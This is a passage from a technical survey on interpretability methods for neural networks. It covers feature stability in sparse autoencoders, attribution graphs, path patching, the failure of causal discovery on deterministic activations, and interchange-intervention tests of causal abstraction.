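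Leask and colleagues attribute the composite features to the pressure for sparsity. Suppose each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe every input, but each input activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per input, so training favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" if the dictionary has room. The two dictionaries imply different causal graphs. With six features, colour and shape are separate nodes that an experimenter can change independently, whereas with nine, changing the colour means turning one node off and another on.

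### Training the same autoencoder again

A simpler test of uniqueness is to train the autoencoder again on the same data with a different random seed. Early results looked reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a close match in another autoencoder of the same size.

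Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia autoencoder appeared in none of the others. Some of these were clearly interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

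The two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and an older training method that penalises the total size of the feature values. They too found that this method gave more stable features than TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest feature values. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

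Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual features across 96 TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The older method gave 81% stable and 0.3% unstable, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

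The unstable features mattered less on average. They mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and removing four of them did less damage than removing one stable feature. This is encouraging for circuits built from features, but an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about any particular behaviour. A behaviour that depends on spelling, for instance, might rely heavily on unstable features.

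Gerasimov and colleagues also found a likely reason for the instability. The unstable features changed from seed to seed, but together they occupied nearly the same subspace every time. To test whether an arbitrary choice of axes could cause this, they generated artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly and found the plane itself, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This is the rotation problem, confined to part of the space. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them in GPT-2.

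A feature that is stable across seeds may not be canonical. Training rewards sparsity whatever the seed, so a composite feature like "blue square" could reappear in all 96 runs. Readable labels are even weaker evidence that a feature is canonical. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatically generated descriptions of the features still scored well, but hardly any features were stable.

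### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic build attribution graphs from learned features. Each graph shows how active features lead to one output token on one prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

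Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. The original attention layers stay in place. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the test excluded the easiest cases.) A model that disagrees half the time is a poor guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a separate *local* replacement model for each prompt, with two corrections:

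- They add error nodes, which supply whatever part of each MLP output the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph contains no explanation of where the missing part came from.
- They freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head puts on each position) and the denominators in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run.

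With these quantities frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The arrow from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a pruning step removes about nine-tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand into larger nodes.

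The graph therefore describes the local replacement model. On the chosen prompt, that model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly, but only because the error nodes make up the difference, so the match is not evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may reach the same outputs by different mechanisms. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns.

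The evidence for an attribution graph has to come from interventions on the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a final digit of 6 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The answer changed from 95 to 98, which fits the graph's prediction that the last digit would be disturbed but the approximate size of the sum would not. They noted that 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. But reversing the features for 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so they advise against reading much into the exact digits. Across their examples, the effects were mostly in the direction the graphs predicted. These experiments held attention patterns fixed, so they test the graphs under the same simplification used to build them.

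Ameisen and colleagues note that one could follow the same procedure with separate transcoders for each layer, or with ordinary MLP neurons. A single prompt can therefore have several attribution graphs with different nodes, each using error terms to match the original output. Such graphs are also now easier to produce than to check. Anthropic published an open-source library for producing them, along with example graphs that nobody had yet analysed.

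### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, each supposed to implement one mechanism. These matrices add up exactly or almost exactly to the original weights, so there is less need for a replacement model with error nodes. The method assumes that each mechanism is simple and that the network uses only a few of them on any given input.

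Adding up to the right weights is not enough to identify the parts. The matrix $V$ from the rotation example splits into two simple pieces in many ways, including these:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 2.4 \\ 2.4 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & -2.4 \\ -2.4 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

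All four pieces have rank one, meaning that each reads and writes a single direction. Requiring that few pieces be active at once can separate the two decompositions. If most inputs have either $h_1$ or $h_2$ equal to zero, the split into (5, 0) and (0, 5) usually needs one piece per input, while the other split needs both. If most inputs lie along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the reverse is true. If inputs are spread evenly in every direction, the requirement favors neither split. The nodes therefore depend on the data as well as the weights, and this method has little basis for dividing a mechanism that is active on every input.

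### When theory guarantees the right variables

Causal representation learning studies when an algorithm can recover hidden causal variables from data. Researchers assume that some true variables, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produced the observations through an unknown function, and look for further assumptions that would let them invert that function. Joshi and colleagues stress that this is impossible without further structure. For example, if two hidden variables are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, any rotation of them is also a pair of independent standard normal variables, so no amount of data can reveal the original axes.

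Under suitable assumptions, the right variables can be recovered up to permutation and rescaling, meaning that their order and units remain unknown. This usually requires data in which the hidden variables have changed in several different ways. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. The method can separate sentiment from topic if sentiment sometimes changes without topic, but it recovers only their combination if they always change together. Such a guarantee would be very useful for a circuit hypothesis, since reordering or rescaling the nodes does not change which node affects which.

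Other results recover only groups of coordinates, called blocks, and leave the coordinates inside each block undetermined. One such result applies to additive decoders, which rebuild each observation by adding up a separate contribution from each block. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether blocks can still serve as causal variables. They consider a low-level causal model over the learned coordinates and a high-level causal model over concepts. Each concept depends on exactly one block, and setting a whole block has the same effect as setting its concept. They ask which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve these relationships.

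Their theorem says that a one-to-one change of coordinates $T$ preserves every such arrangement exactly when

$$T = \sigma \circ D.$$

Here $D$ changes coordinates only within each block, and $\sigma$ reorders the coordinates, with each coordinate keeping its block label. Any other change breaks at least one arrangement, though it may preserve a particular one.

In the rotation example, the theorem implies that rotating $h_1$ and $h_2$ is harmless if both belong to the same block but destroys the correspondence if they represent separate concepts. In the new coordinates, $do(h_1 = 0)$ sets the pair to $(-0.8h_2, 0.6h_2)$. Both values depend on the current value of $h_2$, so the intervention no longer sets a node to a fixed value. Zaghw and colleagues show the same failure with binary variables, where replacing $X_1$ with "$X_1$ XOR $X_2$" turns "set $X_1$ to 0" into "copy the second variable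 into the first".

Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between independently trained autoencoders on artificial data with two blocks. They trained a reference model and ten others, of which they kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately. An edit designed in the reference model had nearly the intended effect in all four, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference model. The conditions were favourable because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts.

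In GPT-2, the reproducible subspace of a sparse autoencoder's unstable features can't be treated as one block in this way. Its effective dimension is around 60% of the whole residual stream, which is far too large for a single concept. The subspace may contain many blocks, but the stability results don't show their boundaries. The theorem from Zaghw and colleagues doesn't help find them, because it assumes the blocks and their concepts are given. Zaghw and colleagues list recovering both from data as an open problem.

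## Deciding which edges exist

Once the nodes are chosen, for example as GPT-2 small's attention heads, the architecture rules out many edges. A head can only affect heads in later layers, and because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, a head's output at one position can only affect that position and later ones. The direction of any edge is therefore known, although in other sciences it is often the hard part to determine.

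The architecture allows any head to affect any head in a later layer, because every head adds its output to the residual stream and every later head takes in the whole stream. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers and 12 heads in each layer, so there are 66 × 144 = 9,504 possible arrows between heads, or three times as many if arrows into a head's query, key and value count separately. All of these arrows exist in the computation graph. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that a behaviour depends on a small number of them.

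Knowing which nodes matter is not enough to determine which edges do. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a toy network, swaps the activations of candidate circuits between a normal run and an altered one, and scores each circuit on four measures, such as whether its activations are enough to restore the normal output. One set of nodes scored highest, but different sets of edges among those nodes tied for the top score, including some that were not subsets of each other. Ties like this are expected when a test swaps a circuit's activations as a single block, because such a test never changes what one node receives from another.

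### Direct and total effects

The total effect of a node A on an output Y is the change in Y when an experimenter changes A and lets everything downstream recompute. The direct effect is the change in Y when the experimenter changes A but holds every node between A and Y at its original value. For the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves A alone and gives the nodes in between the values they would have taken if A had changed. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, define these effects for a network's input features, but the definitions work equally well for heads. If A changes from $a^*$ to $a$, and $M_a$ stands for the values of the intermediate nodes when A is $a$, then for a single input

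$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(a, M_a) - Y(a^*, M_{a^*}),\\
\text{direct} &= Y(a, M_{a^*}) - Y(a^*, M_{a^*}),\\
\text{indirect} &= Y(a^*, M_a) - Y(a^*, M_{a^*}).
\end{aligned}$$

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This is true in linear models but not in general. Suppose M copies A, and Y is 1 only when A and M are both 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. But changing either A or M while the other stays at 0 leaves Y at 0, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although both routes are necessary. Transformers can behave like this because attention multiplies a weight by a value, and an earlier head may influence both.

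Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on the choice of nodes. When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of one head on another in GPT-2 small, they allowed the signal to pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads. An arrow between two heads in their circuit may therefore represent an effect that passes partly through MLP blocks.

### How path patching isolates an edge

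Ordinary activation patching changes a node's value for every component that reads it, while path patching changes it for only some of them. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the indirect-object circuit. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths in any computation graph.

They explain it with a two-layer network in which each layer adds to a running sum:

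$$a = x + f_0(x), \qquad y = a + f_1(a).$$

The full expression for the output is $y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$. The input appears four times, once for each path to the output, so an experimenter can feed a different input into each path. For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$, with a normal input of 1 and an altered input of 0.

| Where $f_0$ takes its altered value | Calculation | Output |
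|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 + 2 + (1 + 2)² | 12 |
| Only in what $f_1$ receives | 1 + 2 + (1 + 0)² | 4 |
| Only in the final sum | 1 + 0 + (1 + 2)² | 10 |
| Everywhere | 1 + 0 + (1 + 0)² | 2 |

Ordinary patching gives only the first and last rows, which show that $f_0$ has a total effect of 10. Path patching shows that 8 of this comes through the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ and 2 through the direct edge to the output.

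Each further layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP blocks, so it has $2^{24}$ paths, or about 17 million, even if we count each attention layer as one function and ignore token positions. Nobody tests these one by one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead start from a hypothesis $H$ that names the important paths. They feed the normal input $x_r$ into those paths and an altered input $x_c$ into all the others, and measure how far the output moves:

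$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big].$$

Here $G$ is the network, $G_H$ is the network with the mixed inputs, $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, and AUE is the average unexplained effect. If the hypothesis is right, the AUE is close to zero.

They applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After a text mentions "Nathan", for example, an induction head makes "athan" more likely the next time "N" appears. In the standard account, a previous token head in an earlier layer marks "athan" as the token that followed "N", and the induction head finds this mark and copies the token. If so, the induction head's keys should have an edge from the previous token head, while its queries and values should come straight from the token embeddings.

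Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these edges in a two-layer transformer with no MLP blocks, using 100,000 passages of web text. On their scale, a hypothesis scores 0% if it does no better than assuming that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% if it matches the model exactly on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. Several first-layer heads attended heavily to their current position, so their outputs provided a second description of the token there. Allowing the induction heads to receive these descriptions too raised the score for the edges into the values from 64.1% to 86.2%, and for the edges into the queries from 48.7% to 72.6%. The score for the edges into the keys hardly improved, and the revised hypothesis as a whole scored 48.6%. The standard account had identified the right induction heads but omitted many of the edges into them.

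A high score shows that the named paths are enough, but not that each one is needed. The hypothesis that every path is important scores 100% by definition, so comparing scores is only informative for hypotheses of similar size.

### Why records of activations are not enough

It would be much cheaper to record activations on many inputs and infer the edges from statistics, as causal discovery does in fields where experiments are difficult. The main tool there is d-separation, a rule for reading off a graph which variables should be independent. It rests on three patterns:

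- In a chain, X → M → Y, X and Y are related, but become independent once M is known.
- In a fork, X ← M → Y, the same is true.
- In a collider, X → M ← Y, X and Y are independent, but become related once M is known. If either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn, then on seeing a wet lawn and learning that it didn't rain, one should suspect the sprinkler.

A set of known nodes blocks a path if it contains the middle node of a chain or fork on that path. A collider blocks the path by itself, unless the set contains the collider or something downstream of it. Two nodes are d-separated when every path between them is blocked.

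Causal discovery then needs two assumptions, set out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026). Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, given its parents, so every d-separation in the graph appears as an independence in the data. The causal faithfulness condition is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation.

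Even with both assumptions, several graphs may fit. The chain X → M → Y, the reversed chain X ← M ← Y and the fork X ← M → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given M, and no other independence. Graphs with the same d-separations are called Markov equivalent. Independence tests cannot distinguish them, which *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls a fundamental limitation of methods based on such tests.

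If the causal faithfulness condition held, Markov equivalence would not prevent recorded activations from identifying a single graph for a neural network. Equivalent graphs connect the same pairs of nodes and differ only in the direction of some arrows, and the order of the layers gives those directions.

Conditional independence testing fails because activations are deterministic. Take the chain X → A → B, where X is a random bit, A copies X and B copies A. Once X is known, A can't vary, so it gives no further information about B. This makes A and B independent given X, even though setting A by hand changes B. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes what the PC algorithm, a standard method, does on a chain like this one. The algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of nodes and deletes the edge between any two it finds independent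 given other nodes. It correctly deletes the edge between X and B, but it also deletes the edge between A and B, which leaves B with no cause.

When three nodes are exact copies of each other, no graph satisfies the causal faithfulness condition. Any two of the nodes are independent given the third, so a faithful graph couldn't have an edge between any pair. But a graph with no edges implies that the nodes are independent, which is false because they are always equal.

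Real activations are rarely exact copies, but determinism is enough to cause the problem. Every activation is constant given the full input, so any two activations are independent given that input, even if one feeds into the other. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same problem arises when a ​summary appears alongside the details it summarises. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their average, and Z equal to Y plus random noise. Then Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X. Any directed acyclic graph (DAG) that implies both of these independencies also implies that Z is independent of X and Y together, but Z depends on Y. A circuit diagram that includes both a concept and the activations that encode it has the same problem.

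Experiments can still show which edges exist in a deterministic network. In the copying chain, do(A=0) changes B, while changing X with A held fixed does not. These two results establish the arrow from A to B and rule out one from X to B. Determinism is a reason to distrust edges inferred from recorded activations, but not edges found by path patching, which doesn't depend on the causal faithfulness condition.

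### Proposed repairs to the graph framework

In 1990, Geiger, Verma and Pearl proposed an extended rule called D-separation, with a capital D. *Causal Networks* (2013), a reissue of work from the late 1980s, gives an early version in which a path is also blocked if the known nodes determine any node on it. In the copying chain, X determines A, so knowing X blocks the path from A to B. Under this rule, the true graph implies the independence in the data that looked like a violation.

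This helps someone who already knows the graph, but it doesn't help find the graph, because a fork in which X is copied directly into both A and B would produce exactly the same records as the chain. The rule also misses some independences because it only accounts for functions that run from parents to children. For example, it misses that X and A are independent given B, which is true because the value of B determines the value of A.

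Other repairs adapt the graph search to deterministic relations. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several. One removes deterministic variables from the model, and others detect deterministic relations and handle them separately. All of these methods recover the graph only up to an equivalence class. Removing deterministic variables would be especially unhelpful here because every activation is determined by the input, so only the input would remain.

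Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space model, which describes the world as a combination of independent factors, such as separate coin flips. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. (Conditioning on a third variable needs a more careful definition of history.) They prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. For example, two coins are always independent, but one coin is independent of "the coins differ" only if the other coin is fair, so that independence counts as accidental.

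A factored space model can include any function of the activations as a variable, which suits features that are directions rather than neurons. But in the copying chain, X, A and B all have the same history, X. Each counts as coming before the others, so the model describes the independences correctly but does not contain the arrow from A to B. The theory also covers only discrete variables. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an interest they have not developed.

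Causal spaces start from interventions instead. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park et al., 2023) defines a causal space as a probability distribution over a set of components, plus a causal kernel for each subset of them. The kernel gives the distribution over the whole system that results from setting that subset to any given values. In the copying chain, the kernels show that setting A changes B but setting B doesn't change A. This difference defines the arrow from A to B, without using independences in the records.

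A causal space for GPT-2 small would need a separate kernel for every subset of its heads, whereas a DAG with a function at each node summarises all of these kernels. Park and colleagues accept that causal spaces are harder to interpret, and that existing frameworks are better at expressing the assumptions needed to identify causes from observational data. The problem of choosing nodes also remains. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests that causal spaces allow causal claims without a commitment to particular variables, but the definition in Park and colleagues requires a system already divided into components. In their example, making it certain that a die shows a six makes every other number impossible, but rolling a six doesn't *cause* the die not to show a two.

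### Edges that single interventions miss

Interventions avoid the problem of determinism, but changing one node at a time and watching the output can still miss edges. The simplest case is cancellation. Suppose that

$$Y = 2X, \qquad Z = 3Y - 6X.$$

Raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 2, which adds 6 to Z, while the direct edge from X to Z subtracts 6. Z doesn't change, so an experimenter who ablates X would conclude that X doesn't affect Z. Holding Y at 0 while raising X reveals the direct edge, because Z falls to −6. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the general condition for this cancellation in a linear model with this shape, which is that the direct weight plus the product of the two indirect weights must equal zero.

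Training does not choose weights at random, so an exact zero may not be as unlikely as it would be with random weights. A total effect near zero is just as misleading in practice. With a direct weight of −5.9, the total effect of X is only 0.1, and a researcher who discards small effects would discard X. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the logit that the name movers raise, so a component that feeds both groups could have a small total effect and two large edges.

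Self-repair is cancellation that the experiment triggers. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They measured direct effects again in the damaged model and called the eight heads with the largest effects backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guess that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test this.

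A head's direct effect on the output can differ from its total effect. Suppose a name mover's contribution to the logit difference, $P$, is normally 4, and a backup head contributes $0.95 \times (4 - P)$, which is normally zero. Removing the name mover raises the backup head's contribution to 3.8, so their combined contribution falls by only 5%. Path patching freezes the backup head at zero and so measures the name mover's full direct effect of 4. Removing the backup head from the undamaged model has no effect, so a search of that model would miss its edge to the output. The edge can be detected if the experimenter first removes the name mover or forces the backup head to be active. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the hypothesis covers only the model's normal operation or also its response to damage.

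Overdetermination, where any one of several pathways is enough to produce an effect, hides edges even when the network does not repair itself after an ablation. Mueller describes how the choice of data can create it. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both excite a neuron that predicts the names of countries. If a question contains both kinds of term, ablating either neuron may change very little. Questions with only one kind would separate the two neurons' effects. Mueller also argues that the missing edges would not be a random sample, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A method that misses redundant causes would then give a biased and incomplete picture of what networks do.

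### When a chain of edges does not add up

Even if every edge in a chain is real, the first node may have no effect on the last. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder didn't cause the survival, since without it the hiker would have been in no danger. This is again a pair of cancelling paths, as the boulder both threatens the hiker and prompts the ducking.

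Even without a second path from A to C, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Let A be 0 or 1, let B = A + 5, and let C be 1 whenever B is greater than 2. Changing A changes B, and setting B to zero changes C, but changing A never changes C. Mueller cites conditions from Halpern that guarantee an effect will carry through: A must be able to produce every value that B can take, and every path from A to C must go through B. The example violates the first condition because A can't bring B below 5. Mueller expects both conditions to fail in most networks, because many nodes feed into each B and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream at one layer is a bottleneck that every path must go through, but it is far too large a node to interpret.

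A method that keeps only nodes with a measurable effect on the output can drop nodes that explain how the model computed an important intermediate result. Mueller found an example in how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4". Marks and colleagues had built a circuit for this behaviour out of sparse autoencoder features. It included a fourth-layer feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller reran the method with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new graph, features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers in any order, which fed features for increasing sequences.

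It also had features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts in the sample more than any general ability to count. Keeping every local edge would soon make a graph too large to read. Mueller recommends keeping some of them, using more varied data to filter out incidental ones, and by default reading each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it joins. On that reading, a path of five edges from a node to the output does not establish that the node affects the output, and showing that requires a separate experiment on the node.

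### Edges that switch on and off

An attention head recomputes its attention weights for every prompt. If it puts almost no weight on a position, it passes on almost nothing from that position, whatever the position contains. Similarly, a ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative. An edge can therefore carry a strong signal on one prompt and none on another.

The causal graph stays the same across prompts. If Y = G × A, then Y has arrows from both G and A on every input, and the function at Y gives A no effect when G is zero. But a circuit diagram is meant to show which edges carry the behaviour, and those edges change with the prompt.

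Averaging edge strengths over prompts can hide how they change from prompt to prompt. Suppose node P contributes 4 to the output and node Q contributes nothing on half of the prompts, and they swap roles on the other half. The averaged graph has two edges of strength 2, which is wrong for every prompt. Averaging can also remove an edge completely. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists XOR connections among the causes of failures of the causal faithfulness condition. In an XOR, changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if the other input is 0 and lowers it by 1 if the other is 1. If both cases are equally common, the average effect is zero, although changing the input flips the output every time.

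Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues partly guard against this by measuring the size of the difference on each input before averaging. They warn that the average unexplained effect can still be low when errors on a few inputs are very large, which may mean the network handles those inputs by a different mechanism. When rare failures matter, they suggest reporting the largest unexplained effect instead.

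The indirect-object circuit shows how an edge can appear on new inputs. Wang and colleagues found the circuit using sentences that repeat only one name, then tested GPT-2 small on passages that repeat both. One of these passages introduces John and Mary, mentions Mary again in an extra sentence, and stops just before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time on passages that repeat both names, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. In the passages that repeat both names, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the last "John". The original sentences contain no second "Mary", so the published circuit has no such connection.

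Drawing a separate graph for each prompt avoids the averaging. Attribution graphs are the main example of this approach, but they freeze the attention patterns and so leave out the switches. For a graph that covers many prompts, it would help to report each edge's average effect and how much that effect varies between prompts. The average alone doesn't distinguish an edge with a steady effect of 2 from one whose effect alternates between 0 and 4.

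### Loops in generated text

A language model generates text by running once for each token and adding the new token to its input. In a graph with one node per component, this creates a cycle. A head in layer 10 influences the output token, and on the next run that token influences a head in layer 2, which influences the head in layer 10. A DAG can represent this only if it is unrolled over time, with a separate node for each component on each run, so that every arrow points to a later layer or a later run. For a 200-token answer, GPT-2 small's 144 heads become at least 28,800 nodes.

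In the unrolled graph, "ablate this head" can mean anything from one intervention at a single step to 200 interventions across the whole answer. Ablating the head at one step may also change a token, which changes the text that every later step works from. To measure the head's other effects on later steps, an experimenter has to hold the generated text fixed, just as one holds intermediate nodes fixed to measure a direct effect.

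Programs often sample each token from the model's probabilities. This adds randomness to the unrolled graph, so the prompt no longer fully determines the activations over a whole answer. But the text so far still determines the activations within each step, so the earlier problem with the causal faithfulness condition remains for edges between heads.

Causal spaces can represent cycles without unrolling. In an example from Park and colleagues, the supply of rice affects its price and the price affects how much farmers grow, and the causal space has one kernel for fixing the supply and another for fixing the price. This is useful when nobody can observe the separate steps of the mutual influence. A language model's steps are easy to observe, so unrolling loses no information. An acyclic graph can also represent accumulation in the residual stream within a single run, although *Comparing Across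 Possible Worlds* also lists this accumulation as something acyclic models don't fit. The stream after layer 3 and the stream after layer 4 can be separate nodes, with an arrow from the first to the second.

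## Higher-level algorithms as causal graphs

When researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in a network, they take the causal graph's nodes and edges from the algorithm. But they also need a rule for deciding when a network with thousands of activations counts as running an algorithm with three or four variables.

### The commuting condition

Consider the task of adding three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One algorithm computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. This algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, an experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In the other, the experimenter translates the intervention first and carries it out in the algorithm. Zaghw and colleagues write the condition as

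$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L^{I})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H^{\omega(I)}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and $I$ is an intervention on the network. Solve gives the values of all the variables under the intervention. The map $\tau$ translates network states into algorithm states, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions.

Suppose a network's hidden layer holds $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = c$, and its output is $h_1 + h_2$. On the input $(a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3)$, setting $h_1$ to 9 gives an output of 12. This intervention corresponds to do(S=9) in the algorithm, which then also outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network and the algorithm must match in this way for every intervention in an agreed set, so the algorithm has to predict how the network responds to interventions as well as its normal output.

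### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Most values an experimenter could put into $h_1$ would never occur in practice. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by copying the value of $h_1$ from a run on another input, called the source, into the run on the original input, called the base.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, $S$ changes from 3 to 9 and the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The table compares this with two networks that add three numbers correctly.

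| Hidden layer | Base values | Source values | Activation copied | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a+b,\ c)$ | (3, 3) | (9, 7) | first | 12 |
| $(a,\ b+c)$ | (1, 5) | (4, 12) | first | 9 |
| $(a,\ b+c)$ | (1, 5) | (4, 12) | second | 13 |

Only the first network agrees with the algorithm. The second computes $b + c$ instead, and neither of its activations behaves like $S$.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

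$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{\text{network}}^{(i)} = y_{\text{algorithm}}^{(i)}\,\big].$$

A false hypothesis can have an IIA well above zero. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, there are 64 ordered pairs of base and source inputs. Matching $S$ with the first activation of the second network gives the right answer whenever the base and source have the same $b$. This is true of half the pairs, so the IIA is 50%. Matching $S$ with the second activation gives 37.5%. Even an IIA of 100% doesn't show that an algorithm is unique, since Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that each reached 100% on the same XOR network.

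### Searching for an alignment

Interchanging single neurons only works if each variable has neurons of its own. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, describe a small network that carries out an intuitive algorithm exactly, but only in combinations of neurons. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such combinations. The method works on one layer at a time, and its main steps are:

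1. The researcher chooses an algorithm and a layer, and decides how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get.
2. The program starts with an invertible alignment map $\phi$, which turns the layer's activations into a new set of coordinates. In the original method, $\phi$ is a rotation.
3. It draws a base and a source input, performs the interchange in the algorithm, and records the resulting output as the target.
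4. It runs the network on both inputs, applies $\phi$ to the two hidden states, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, applies $\phi^{-1}$ to get back to ordinary activations, and finishes the run.
5. It adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent to make the target output more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many such pairs, the researcher measures the IIA on pairs that the program did not use in training.

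The search therefore optimises $\phi$ for the same agreement that later serves as evidence for the hypothesis. The strength of that evidence depends on how much freedom $\phi$ has.

### With no limit on the map

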